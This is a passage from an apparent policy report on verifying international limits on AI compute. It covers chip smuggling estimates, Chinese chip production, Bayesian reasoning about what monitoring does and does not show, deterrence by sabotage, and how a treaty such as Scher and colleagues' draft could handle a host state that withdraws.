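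In the largest indictment to date, the US Department of Justice accused several employees of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and suggests that most of the servers did. It also alleges that the front company could not have stored or used as many servers as it was buying. Someone who compared its orders with its floor space might have noticed this without tracking any chips.

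These two cases account for about nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. Prosecutors or journalists described a few thousand chips or fewer in most of the other cases. Many of the allegations have not been proved in court.

Epoch estimates the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. One starts from the alleged cases and adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell.

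| Estimate of smuggling to China through 2025 | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From diverted shipments | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesses. For the first, Epoch assumes that investigators discover about a quarter of diversions, a figure based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, discussed in its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, was about 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

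Smuggled chips also affect the worldwide balance. Epoch leaves them out of its figure for China, but the makers sold them to somebody, so many of them are presumably in the 3.36 million that it assigns to other owners. If all 660,000 are, they make up about a fifth of that category.

Smuggling might be harder under a treaty. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so dealers can advertise openly. A treaty signed by China could close that market if Beijing enforced it. But the smugglers in Epoch's cases were private businesses, and a government that had decided to cheat could offer more money and better cover.

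### Chips made in China

Foreign records do not include chips that China makes for itself. Huawei designs the Ascend series, the main Chinese AI chips. In 2025 it nominally overtook Nvidia as the leading source of new AI computing power in China, partly because official Nvidia exports to China paused that year.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a projection that Huawei would produce 1.9 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025. It projects that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips of all kinds by the end of 2025, not counting smuggled ones. Combined with Epoch's figure of 1.12 million H100-equivalents, this implies that the average chip would have about a quarter of an H100's computing power. The comparison is loose because the 4.6 million includes expected deliveries of American chips that export controls later stopped.

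In 2022 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made 7-nanometer-class chips without EUV machines. It used older lithography equipment and split each fine pattern into several coarser exposures, which takes more steps for each wafer. CSIS reports that Huawei was also testing a prototype EUV machine and planned 5-nanometer production in 2026 and large volumes in 2027. If Huawei achieved these aims, it would break ASML's monopoly.

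Memory may be the tighter limit. China bought much of its HBM abroad until the United States restricted sales at the end of 2024. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December of that year. If a chip needs eight stacks, that month's shipments could supply nearly 900,000 chips. A stockpile like this lets a country keep making chips for some time after its suppliers stop cooperating, and a foreign verifier can only estimate how much is left. Once the stockpile ran out, Huawei would depend on smuggled memory and what Chinese companies could produce.

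Chinese chip production still looks modest by most measures. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. IFP, a think tank that argues for tighter export controls, says restrictions on manufacturing equipment prevent Chinese companies from making AI chips at scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply, so foreign producers have considerable leverage.

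The figures are uncertain, though. Charts in Federal Reserve (2026) show Chinese computing capacity as a lower bound because little reliable information is available. CSIS expects Chinese factories' capacity and yields to remain opaque, and thinks the United States might not discover a major advance until one or two years later. A 10 percent error in Huawei's projected output would amount to 190,000 chips.

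### A secret chip factory

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build secretly today, and they expect this to hold for the next few years. As the computing needed for a violation falls, simpler chips will be enough and a hidden factory will become more feasible, but they think such a factory would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

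The main obstacle for a cheat is equipping and staffing a chip factory, not the number of chips needed. If one wafer yields 30 working processors, 8,000 processors take fewer than 270 wafers. But a factory that makes 270 wafers still needs nearly every type of machine used to make 270,000, along with the chemicals, the clean rooms and people who know how to run them. A chip factory therefore can't shrink nearly as much as a data center, which can fit in a shipping container.

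A government that makes chips openly has an easier option, which is to understate what a known factory produces. The output of working chips is

$$G = W \times d \times y$$

where *W* is the number of wafers, *d* the number of chips on each and *y* the yield, the fraction that work. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 chips on each. At a true yield of 50 percent it makes 300,000 working chips. If it reported 40 percent, it could divert 60,000 without hiding a single wafer.

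Inspectors could catch this only by testing rejected chips or watching the factory destroy them. Sales records from foreign equipment makers would help inspectors estimate how many wafers the factory could process, but not how many chips worked.

### American operators of foreign data centers

Companies that run data centers abroad might also substitute for the host's cooperation. An operator can record who uses its chips and enforce rules on them. It has to obey both its home government and the host country's government.

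In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. The projects were worth $360 billion in total, and some were only planned. The number of chips was usually unknown, so in those cases they used investment value as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects |
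|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

(Companies from third countries ran most of the remaining projects, but almost none of the value.) Richardson and colleagues combine the 48 percent with an outside estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

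$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 0.76$$

So the US government might be able to claim some legal authority over about three-quarters of the world's capacity. They rightly call this an initial estimate. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction, and more than a third of the investment has no known operator. The sample also has little information about China, where American operators are presumably rare.

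Most of that 76 percent is in the United States itself, where American authority does nothing to reassure other countries. Even where Washington has a legal claim over computing abroad, Richardson and colleagues expect that it would have to negotiate with host governments, as it has over American demands for data stored in other countries.

A host that didn't want to negotiate would have stronger options. It could forbid the operator from reporting to a foreign government and prosecute local employees who did. It could insist that a domestic company run the site, or seize the building and put in its own technicians. The American company might be able to lock its software remotely, but the chips would still be on site, where someone else could reprogram them. Other states would notice a seizure at once and could treat it as a warning, but a quiet order to falsify reports would be much harder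 to detect.

American operators therefore help most in friendly countries that want to keep them, and least in the countries where an agreement would most need verification.

### Producer states and China

Monitoring based on records from chip makers and foreign operators still requires consent, but much of it must come from the governments of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States rather than from the host, and from companies that have commercial reasons to keep their customers' orders secret. Any of them could withdraw, but a host that depends on imports can't make that decision for them. Monitoring could therefore continue despite a dispute with the host, as long as the producers kept cooperating.

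The arrangement would look one-sided to Chinese officials. Epoch's import data suggest that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. To check the American total, Chinese officials would have to rely on records kept by American companies and by suppliers in countries that depend on American protection. They could reasonably ask to put their own inspectors in the packaging plants.

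For a country that makes no AI chips, delivery records give a maximum for its legal stock, to which a verifier would add an allowance for smuggling. For China they give only a minimum, because China is both a producer and a host. Foreign companies can report how many chips and machines they sold there, but not how many working chips Chinese factories produced. Inspectors would need Beijing's permission to enter the factories and find out.

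## How much should a state trust what monitoring does and does not show?

Monitoring usually finds no sign of a violation. The packaging plant's books balance to within a percent, and satellites photograph no new rows of cooling towers. How much this should reassure a government depends on how likely the monitors were to notice a violation if there had been one.

### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the correct way to revise an estimate after new evidence. Let *p* be the chance, judged beforehand, that a state is cheating. Let *d* be the chance that monitoring catches a violation, and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm about an honest state. If monitoring then finds nothing, the chance of cheating becomes

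$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an AI agreement. Suppose *p* is 20 percent and *f* is 5 percent. Out of 1,000 such states, 200 cheat and 800 are honest, and monitoring correctly raises no alarm about 760 of the honest ones. If it catches 90 percent of violations, it misses 20 cheating states, so 20 of the 780 states with clean records are cheating, or about 2.6 percent. If it catches only 30 percent, it misses 140, and the chance that a state with a clean record is cheating falls only from 20 percent to about 16 percent (140 in 900).

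| Violations that monitoring catches | Chance of cheating after silence | Chance of cheating after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 60% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 30% | 16% | 60% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, monitors are as likely to raise an alarm about an honest state as about a cheating one, so a government learns nothing from an alarm or from the absence of one.

No single row applies to AI data centers, because detection rates fall steeply as facilities get smaller. A year without detections could be good evidence against a hidden site with 100,000 chips but practically no evidence against one with 100.

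Repeated searches help only if each has an independent chance of detecting cheating. If that chance is 30 percent a year, five years without a detection would lower the probability of cheating from 20 percent to about 5. But if satellites can't tell a disguised cluster from a paper mill this year, they will probably fail next year for the same reason. A new defector or a suspicious order for spare parts would provide a separate chance of detection.

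The nuclear record gives some idea of achievable detection rates. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest monitoring systems for test bans, safeguards and arms limits, but these systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. Even a system that catches half of all violations has a one in eight chance of catching three out of three. Undiscovered violations also wouldn't appear in the record.

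The starting estimate matters too. If a government begins 80 percent sure that a rival is cheating, and its monitoring catches 30 percent of violations, finding nothing lowers its estimate only to about 75 percent. American intelligence agencies were in a similar position before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the agencies based their belief in continuing Iraqi weapons programs almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden programs before, so the lack of direct evidence didn't surprise them. But Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996. The agencies were right that finding nothing is weak evidence when a state is skilled at hiding its programs, but this meant their conclusion rested on their initial suspicion.

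### When the host ends access

Bayes' rule also applies to a host that expels inspectors or disconnects their equipment. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of cheating states do this at some point and 10 percent of honest ones do. Out of the same 1,000 states, 100 cheats and 80 honest states end access. The chance that a state which has ended access is cheating is then

$$\frac{100}{100 + 80} \approx 56\%$$

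up from 20 percent. If 30 percent of honest states would also have withdrawn, the figure is only 29 percent. If half of them would have, it stays at 20 and the withdrawal is no evidence of cheating.

So the other parties have to ask how many honest governments would have suspended inspections in the host's position. In a war, most of them might. Iran cited the attacks on its territory and Russia cited the war in Ukraine, and an honest government could have had either reason. A host may also suspend inspections to bargain, planning to restore them in return for sanctions relief or better terms.

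Fear of espionage can be an equally innocent reason to obstruct inspectors, and Iraq had grounds for it. During the 1990s the United States was secretly helping Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved Saddam's palaces or the Special Security Office. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts pointed out that the regime might be protecting itself. Knowing which sites Iraq had closed didn't help much in telling these motives apart, because the Special Security Office was in charge of both hiding weapons programs and keeping Saddam alive.

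Cheats may also be less likely to withdraw than assumed in the example. A government with a hidden cluster has good reason to keep admitting inspectors to its declared data centers, because they will find nothing there and ending the inspections would attract attention.

The loss of later evidence may matter more than what the withdrawal itself suggests about the host. Suppose that inspectors would have caught 90 percent of violations and that satellites and spies catch 30 percent. If the withdrawal raised the other parties' estimate of the chance that the host is violating the agreement to 56 percent, a year in which remote monitoring finds nothing lowers it only to 48 percent. Even if the withdrawal revealed nothing about the host, their estimate after such a year would be 16 percent, compared with 2.6 percent if inspectors had stayed and found nothing.

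### Independent and host-supplied evidence

These calculations assume that the evidence is genuine. How a government can check this depends on who controls the instruments and records.

| Evidence | Who controls it | How another state can check it | What can remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic records and air samples from abroad | Several states | Compare recordings from different countries | The cause of a faint signal |
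| Satellite images | The satellite's owner | Obtain another image of the same place | What is under the roof |
| Seals, cameras and network taps | The verifier, until the host disconnects them | Authenticate the data and examine the equipment | Activity that bypasses the equipment |
| Declarations and stored records | The host | Compare them with inspections and suppliers' books | Whatever the host left out |
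| Chip makers' sales records | Companies in the producer states | Compare the records of different suppliers | Where the chips are now |
| Spies and intercepted messages | One intelligence agency | Often there is no way | Whether the agency is mistaken or lying |

Analysts can check independent sensors against one another. To fake a seismic record convincingly, a government would have to alter recordings in several countries so that the arrival times still matched. When the United States accused China over the signal of June 2020, Norwegian seismologists didn't have to rely on either government's account of the ground motion.

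Data from inside the host country need authentication. A camera or power meter can sign its readings, as an AI chip can sign its reports, but the signature doesn't show that the device was measuring the right thing. An operator could bypass the meter with a second power cable, and every reading would still be authentic. Somebody therefore has to examine the building as well as the data. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's design checks to make sure a data center has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

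### Secret evidence and other governments

An intelligence agency may have excellent evidence that it can't show to anyone. If it hacked into a hidden data center, publishing what it found would tell the host which computers to disconnect. Coe and Vaynman relate this to a "disclosure dilemma" described by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson. A state that reveals a violation may lose its ability to detect the next one, and may also make other states wonder why they should keep complying.

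If the agency keeps its evidence secret, other governments can judge only the accusation. Suppose a third country initially sees a 20 percent chance that the accused state is cheating, and thinks that the accuser would denounce a cheating rival 80 percent of the time and an honest one 40 percent of the time. The accusation raises its estimate only to 33 percent, even if the accuser is certain. A country that distrusted the accuser more would hardly change its estimate.

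A state that cannot reveal its secret evidence can use it to decide where to look for evidence that can be shared. Baker describes how national agencies voluntarily give the IAEA tips about possible undeclared sites, which it then investigates. The inspectors can report what they find without revealing which agency supplied the tip. This depends on the host letting them in and not regarding them as working for that agency.

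### When inspection helps an attacker

Inspectors who learn enough to reassure one government may also learn enough to help it attack. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason why arms control agreements are rare. In their model, one state may secretly arm and another tries to detect it. Without the discount they apply to future gains and losses, the first state has no reason to cheat if

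$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)] \times S \ge \lambda G - k$$

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, after which everyone knows about it, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the cheating state loses if the deal collapses, *G* is what it gains from the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The faster a state can arm, the more closely the other has to watch it. With the arbitrary values *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1, monitoring must catch at least 22 percent of failed attempts if an attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, and at least 62.5 percent if that chance is 20 percent.

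If satellites and spies provide that level of monitoring, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the host has to reveal more, which may improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war. If the host reveals too much, the monitoring state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the host can prove its compliance without revealing that much.

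Coe and Vaynman test this on several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because it had let its stocks of war material run down, and France might have stopped relying on British protection if it had found out. In the 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit Soviet missile sites anytime and anywhere, then concluded that it couldn't accept the same terms. The eventual treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a sensor at a Soviet missile factory to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

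The cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them and judged how severe the conflict was largely from what officials said during arguments over inspections. A government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always cite security as its reason. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics and argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make adversaries more willing to sign an agreement.

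The theory gives different answers for different limits on AI. A cap on the size of new data centers would resemble the limits on battleships, because a very large site takes more than a year to build and is difficult to hide. States could perhaps agree to that without inspections. A limit on what the chips compute is different, because a big site could finish a forbidden run in under a day and the same chips do valuable civilian work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that states don't want to give up the civilian uses of a technology in order to control the military ones. A verifier would need access to tell civilian and military uses apart.

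How much that access would expose is less clear. Baker argues that disclosing locations should be tolerable, since nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He also thinks methods that protect private data could largely settle worries about stolen secrets. The missile-factory sensor is a fair precedent for equipment that produces only a yes-or-no result.

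An inspector would still see how the building gets its power and cooling, where the cables run and how the guards work. These details would interest a saboteur more than someone planning a missile strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, so an inspection would add little to that danger.

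By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, the risk looks fairly mild for a commercial data center in a country with a free press, where outsiders already know a lot, but severe for a military one, where inspectors could learn about unrelated programs. An agreement might therefore give inspectors access to most of the world's computing capacity but leave out the sites that rival governments worry about most.

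### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the vulnerability of data centers to deter projects that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems to be heading toward it, because a state that had it alone might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger them all. They also expect a government that foresees this sabotage to hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

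To sabotage a rival's AI project, a state would first use spies to find out what the rival was building. Insiders might then tamper with training data, or hackers might quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data center or threaten other targets.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the project is finished, so it needs to know how far along the project is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise argues that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's progress and to be able to sabotage it.

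Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could reliably observe a rival's progress in AI. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm could matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Progress could also come too quickly for spies to follow, or take place across many laboratories. And an agency that penetrates a rival's laboratory to monitor it can also steal its methods, so spying could raise tensions.

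Arnold worries that governments would then err in both directions. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or American spies might miss a new model design until it was too late. If each side expected the other to strike on suspicion, each would be tempted to strike first.

The illustrative figures give a rough idea of how often a government might attack the wrong target. When monitoring catches 90 percent of violations, 18 percent of alarms concern an honest state, and that share rises to 40 percent when monitoring catches only 30 percent of violations. An honest state with a 5 percent chance of setting off a false alarm each year has about a 40 percent chance of setting off at least one in ten years.

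Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopted their proposal. They want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage and to begin with mild measures, which would leave time to correct a mistake. The activity they most want to deter is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. David Abecassis, who wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, long enough to respond.

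Critics, including Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also object that sabotage has no trigger as clear as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

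Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger doesn't come only from their proposal, but a false alarm does more harm when governments have prepared attacks to launch in response. They also expect verification to supplement espionage over time, and states to accept it because of the threat of sabotage. That brings back the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, since the host would be opening its data centers to a government that had announced it was ready to disable them.

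The threat of sabotage also makes a refusal harder to interpret, because an honest government facing that threat would have good reason to protect its data centers against attack and reject transparency. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, say that if a rival does both, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". They compare their approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force, but after the strikes of June 2025 inspectors could no longer count Iran's enriched uranium.

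In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney assesses the theory for the case in which China tries to stop an American project. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 percent chance that it would then act, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage or the threat of it would delay AI development by at least six months. The three estimates are personal judgments. He thinks that whether such a standoff lasted would depend on verification.

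Better security at AI companies would make spying and sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to both, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney mentions that those who favor the approach could possibly remedy this by having companies not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing. Weaker security could also let those rivals steal the models.

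## How should a treaty be designed when the host can withdraw?

A host can expel inspectors, disconnect their equipment or leave a treaty altogether, and drafters can't stop it just by forbidding these things. They can try to make sure that the other parties still have time to act:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{finish}}$$

Here $t_{\text{notice}}$ is the time the other parties take to notice that something is wrong, $t_{\text{respond}}$ is the time they then need to stop the host, and $t_{\text{finish}}$ is the time the host needs to complete the forbidden act.

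### Expelling inspectors from a 100,000-chip site

Suppose a host expels the inspectors from a data center with 100,000 H100s and starts a forbidden training run the same hour. The other parties know this immediately, so $t_{\text{notice}}$ is close to zero. At the speed assumed earlier, the site needs about 7 hours for $10^{24}$ FLOP, 3 days for $10^{25}$ and 29 days for $10^{26}$. Governments could hardly convene a meeting in 7 hours. In 29 days they could issue an ultimatum and perhaps prepare a cyberattack on the site's power supply, but economic sanctions usually take longer to change a government's mind.

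The test also gives the largest number of H100s a host could have if the other parties need *R* days to respond to a run of *C* FLOP:

$$N = \frac{C}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400 \times R}$$

| Time needed to respond | Limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP | Limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP | Limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 29,000 chips | 290,000 chips | 2.9 million chips |
| 7 days | 4,100 | 41,000 | 410,000 |
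| 30 days | 960 | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| 90 days | 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 |

China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For a stock of that size, a response would be fast enough only if it came within a day and the highest of these limits applied. This overstates the danger somewhat, because no country could use all its chips on one run.

A cap on the size of each site does little without a cap on the national total, because a host that withdraws can use all its sites together. A single site with 10,000 chips needs ten times as long as one with 100,000 to do the same computation. But if the host linked ten sites of 10,000 chips and the slow connections doubled the computing needed, it would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 14 hours and $10^{26}$ in 58 days, only twice as long as a single site with 100,000 chips would take. The other parties would also have ten sites to disable instead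 of one, though each one they disabled would slow the run.

Hidden sites can fail the test however slowly they work, because the other parties may not notice them at all.

A host can also break a legal limit long before it builds something dangerous. If a dangerous model took $10^{27}$ FLOP, a site with 100,000 chips would pass a limit of $10^{24}$ on the first day but need 290 days to train the model. A low limit is useful because it leaves time to respond, but that time shrinks as training methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, the same site would need 32 days.

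### What different clauses would buy

A cap on new large sites, like the limits on battleships between the world wars, doesn't depend on inspectors, so the host's withdrawal weakens it least. The other parties would have most of the construction period to respond. But a cap does nothing about existing sites. It would also block legitimate projects and encourage companies to build many smaller sites.

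A treaty could gather the chips in a few declared places, which makes them easier to count. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, only one of which includes this step. They consider it a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point. This works only while the operator obeys the treaty. After a withdrawal, the host controls the switch, and the other parties would have to attack the site to cut the power. Gathering the chips also makes it easier for the host to connect them for a large run.

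Drafters could offset this by requiring slow links between groups of chips. The host would then have to rewire the site before it could train a large model. The rewiring time is uncertain, but even two weeks would be much better than seven hours.

A ban on concealment and interference, like those in the Cold War treaties, has little downside. It would make covering the cooling equipment a violation in itself, which could give early warning. But New START's ban lapsed with the treaty, so drafters would need to state that this one continues after a withdrawal. A host that had withdrawn might still ignore it.

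Challenge inspections can reveal cheating by a host that wants to stay in the treaty. They also expose the host to espionage, and they end if it withdraws.

The other parties would lose less from a withdrawal if they already held copies of the chip registers and monitoring records, instead of leaving them in the host country, as happened with the camera recordings in Iran. But the host couldn't take the data back. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a government has to consider what rivals might infer from stored records with future AI systems, as well as what they can infer today. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is.

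A treaty could also make the loss of monitoring itself a violation. If inspectors lost access or a sensor stopped transmitting for more than, say, 12 hours, agreed consequences would follow whatever the reason. The parties wouldn't have to prove the host's intent, and the host would know the consequences of withdrawal in advance. However, an honest host could lose a sensor in a power failure or have to evacuate inspectors during a war. The first consequences should therefore be reversible, such as a halt to chip deliveries, although this wouldn't affect the chips the host already has.

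Of these measures, only chips that fail closed could take effect within seven hours without anyone making a decision, if their licenses were short enough. But a capable state might break the lock, and the host would be giving other governments power over its economy.

### Scher and colleagues' draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines most of these clauses. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote it as a model agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The four want to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

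The draft divides training runs into three bands:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorized exceptions such as medical technology |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Needs approval, using only methods on an approved list |
| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | Unrestricted |

The ceiling is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, to leave some room for better training methods. For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

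Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s could reach the ceiling in two years. The earlier estimate of five years assumed a slower number format. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they are as long as nobody linked them or moved them to avoid monitoring.

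Each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips, register them and bring them into declared facilities. Existing large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. If the other parties lost access just before an update, their latest complete list would be almost three months old.

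Inspectors would be on site continuously, and the operator would have to switch the chips off if monitoring couldn't provide enough assurance. Military sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. This might make the agreement easier to accept, but the host could disconnect the automated equipment too.

Some provisions are meant to slow a host down after it withdraws. The coalition could cap yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and methods for training across unmonitored sites.

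### How the draft handles violations and withdrawal

A party that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation. The suspected state would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If that didn't settle the matter, the coalition's Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. These steps take up to six days, not counting the Council's deliberations. In that time 100,000 chips could perform about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is 20 times the ceiling of $10^{24}$. The procedure would finish before the host reached the ceiling only if the host had fewer than about 4,800 chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the five-day deadline may have to be shorter.

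The Council's more serious weakness is that it could order an inspection only by consensus. Its initial members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites or a recommendation of sanctions against itself. The draft's list of possible monitoring methods includes a way for the Council to disable chips remotely, but that would also require consensus. Under the 1996 test-ban treaty, by contrast, a suspected state has no veto over inspections.

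The draft instead relies on each country's own intelligence services and on a clause about "Protective Actions". A party with credible evidence that another state was trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement could sabotage the project, seize chips or use military force. Except in an emergency, it would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first. It would have to announce its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and the Council would review the action.

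This could be fast enough to pass the timing test, but the draft doesn't specify whether expelling inspectors counts as credible evidence. A government that attacked on the first day might hit an honest host, but waiting for proof might take too long.

A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to send its larger groups of chips and its chip-making machines abroad, or make them permanently unusable, under foreign supervision. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

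The notice period protects the other parties only if the chips leave. If the host gave notice and then expelled the inspectors, it could finish training a model of $10^{27}$ FLOP on 100,000 chips more than two months before the notice period ended. Drafters could reduce the risk by requiring the host to give up its largest sites in the first weeks. A government that had already decided to cheat might still refuse, or give no notice at all.

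Scher and colleagues know that barriers to withdrawal can fail. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear program despite UN sanctions. They therefore list stronger options that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centers, or require several governments to license every new chip. They could also put important AI facilities in third countries, which could seize or destroy the equipment if its owner withdrew from the treaty.

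Keeping the chips in third countries looks best on timing, because a government that left the treaty wouldn't have them on its own soil. But the government would have to trust another country with its data and much of its computing, which neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept.

### Warning instead of limits

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers a less demanding bargain. The United States and China would continue developing AI, but each would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computing and let the other monitor it. AI laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and could request access if something didn't match.

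Withdrawal would be less dangerous under this arrangement. If China stopped its declarations, American laboratories would still be training models, and the United States could speed up their work. It wouldn't have to shut down a Chinese data center in seven hours. The response only has to be fast enough to prevent the other side from gaining a lasting lead.

The bargain depends on what the two governments expect from the race. Daley thinks reciprocal warning is plausible if neither expects a small lead to last and both fear the cost of an emergency effort to catch up. A leading state that expected a permanent and decisive advantage would have little reason to warn its rival. He doesn't claim that the two governments meet these conditions now.

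Warnings also have to arrive in time. Daley writes that discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants chips or operators to report during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious runs, and consequences that increase in steps, perhaps starting with extra inspections or the suspension of market access.

Daley describes a cycle that could cause both proposals to fail. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which increases doubt about whether it is complying. Critics in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better AI can make this worse, because it helps inspectors extract secrets from the same data they use to detect violations.

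To slow this cycle, Daley proposes letting the host check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants experts from both sides to test monitoring methods before negotiators take fixed positions. Scientists preparing for the test-ban treaty did this for two decades, which would be much too slow for AI.

### Objections to strict terms

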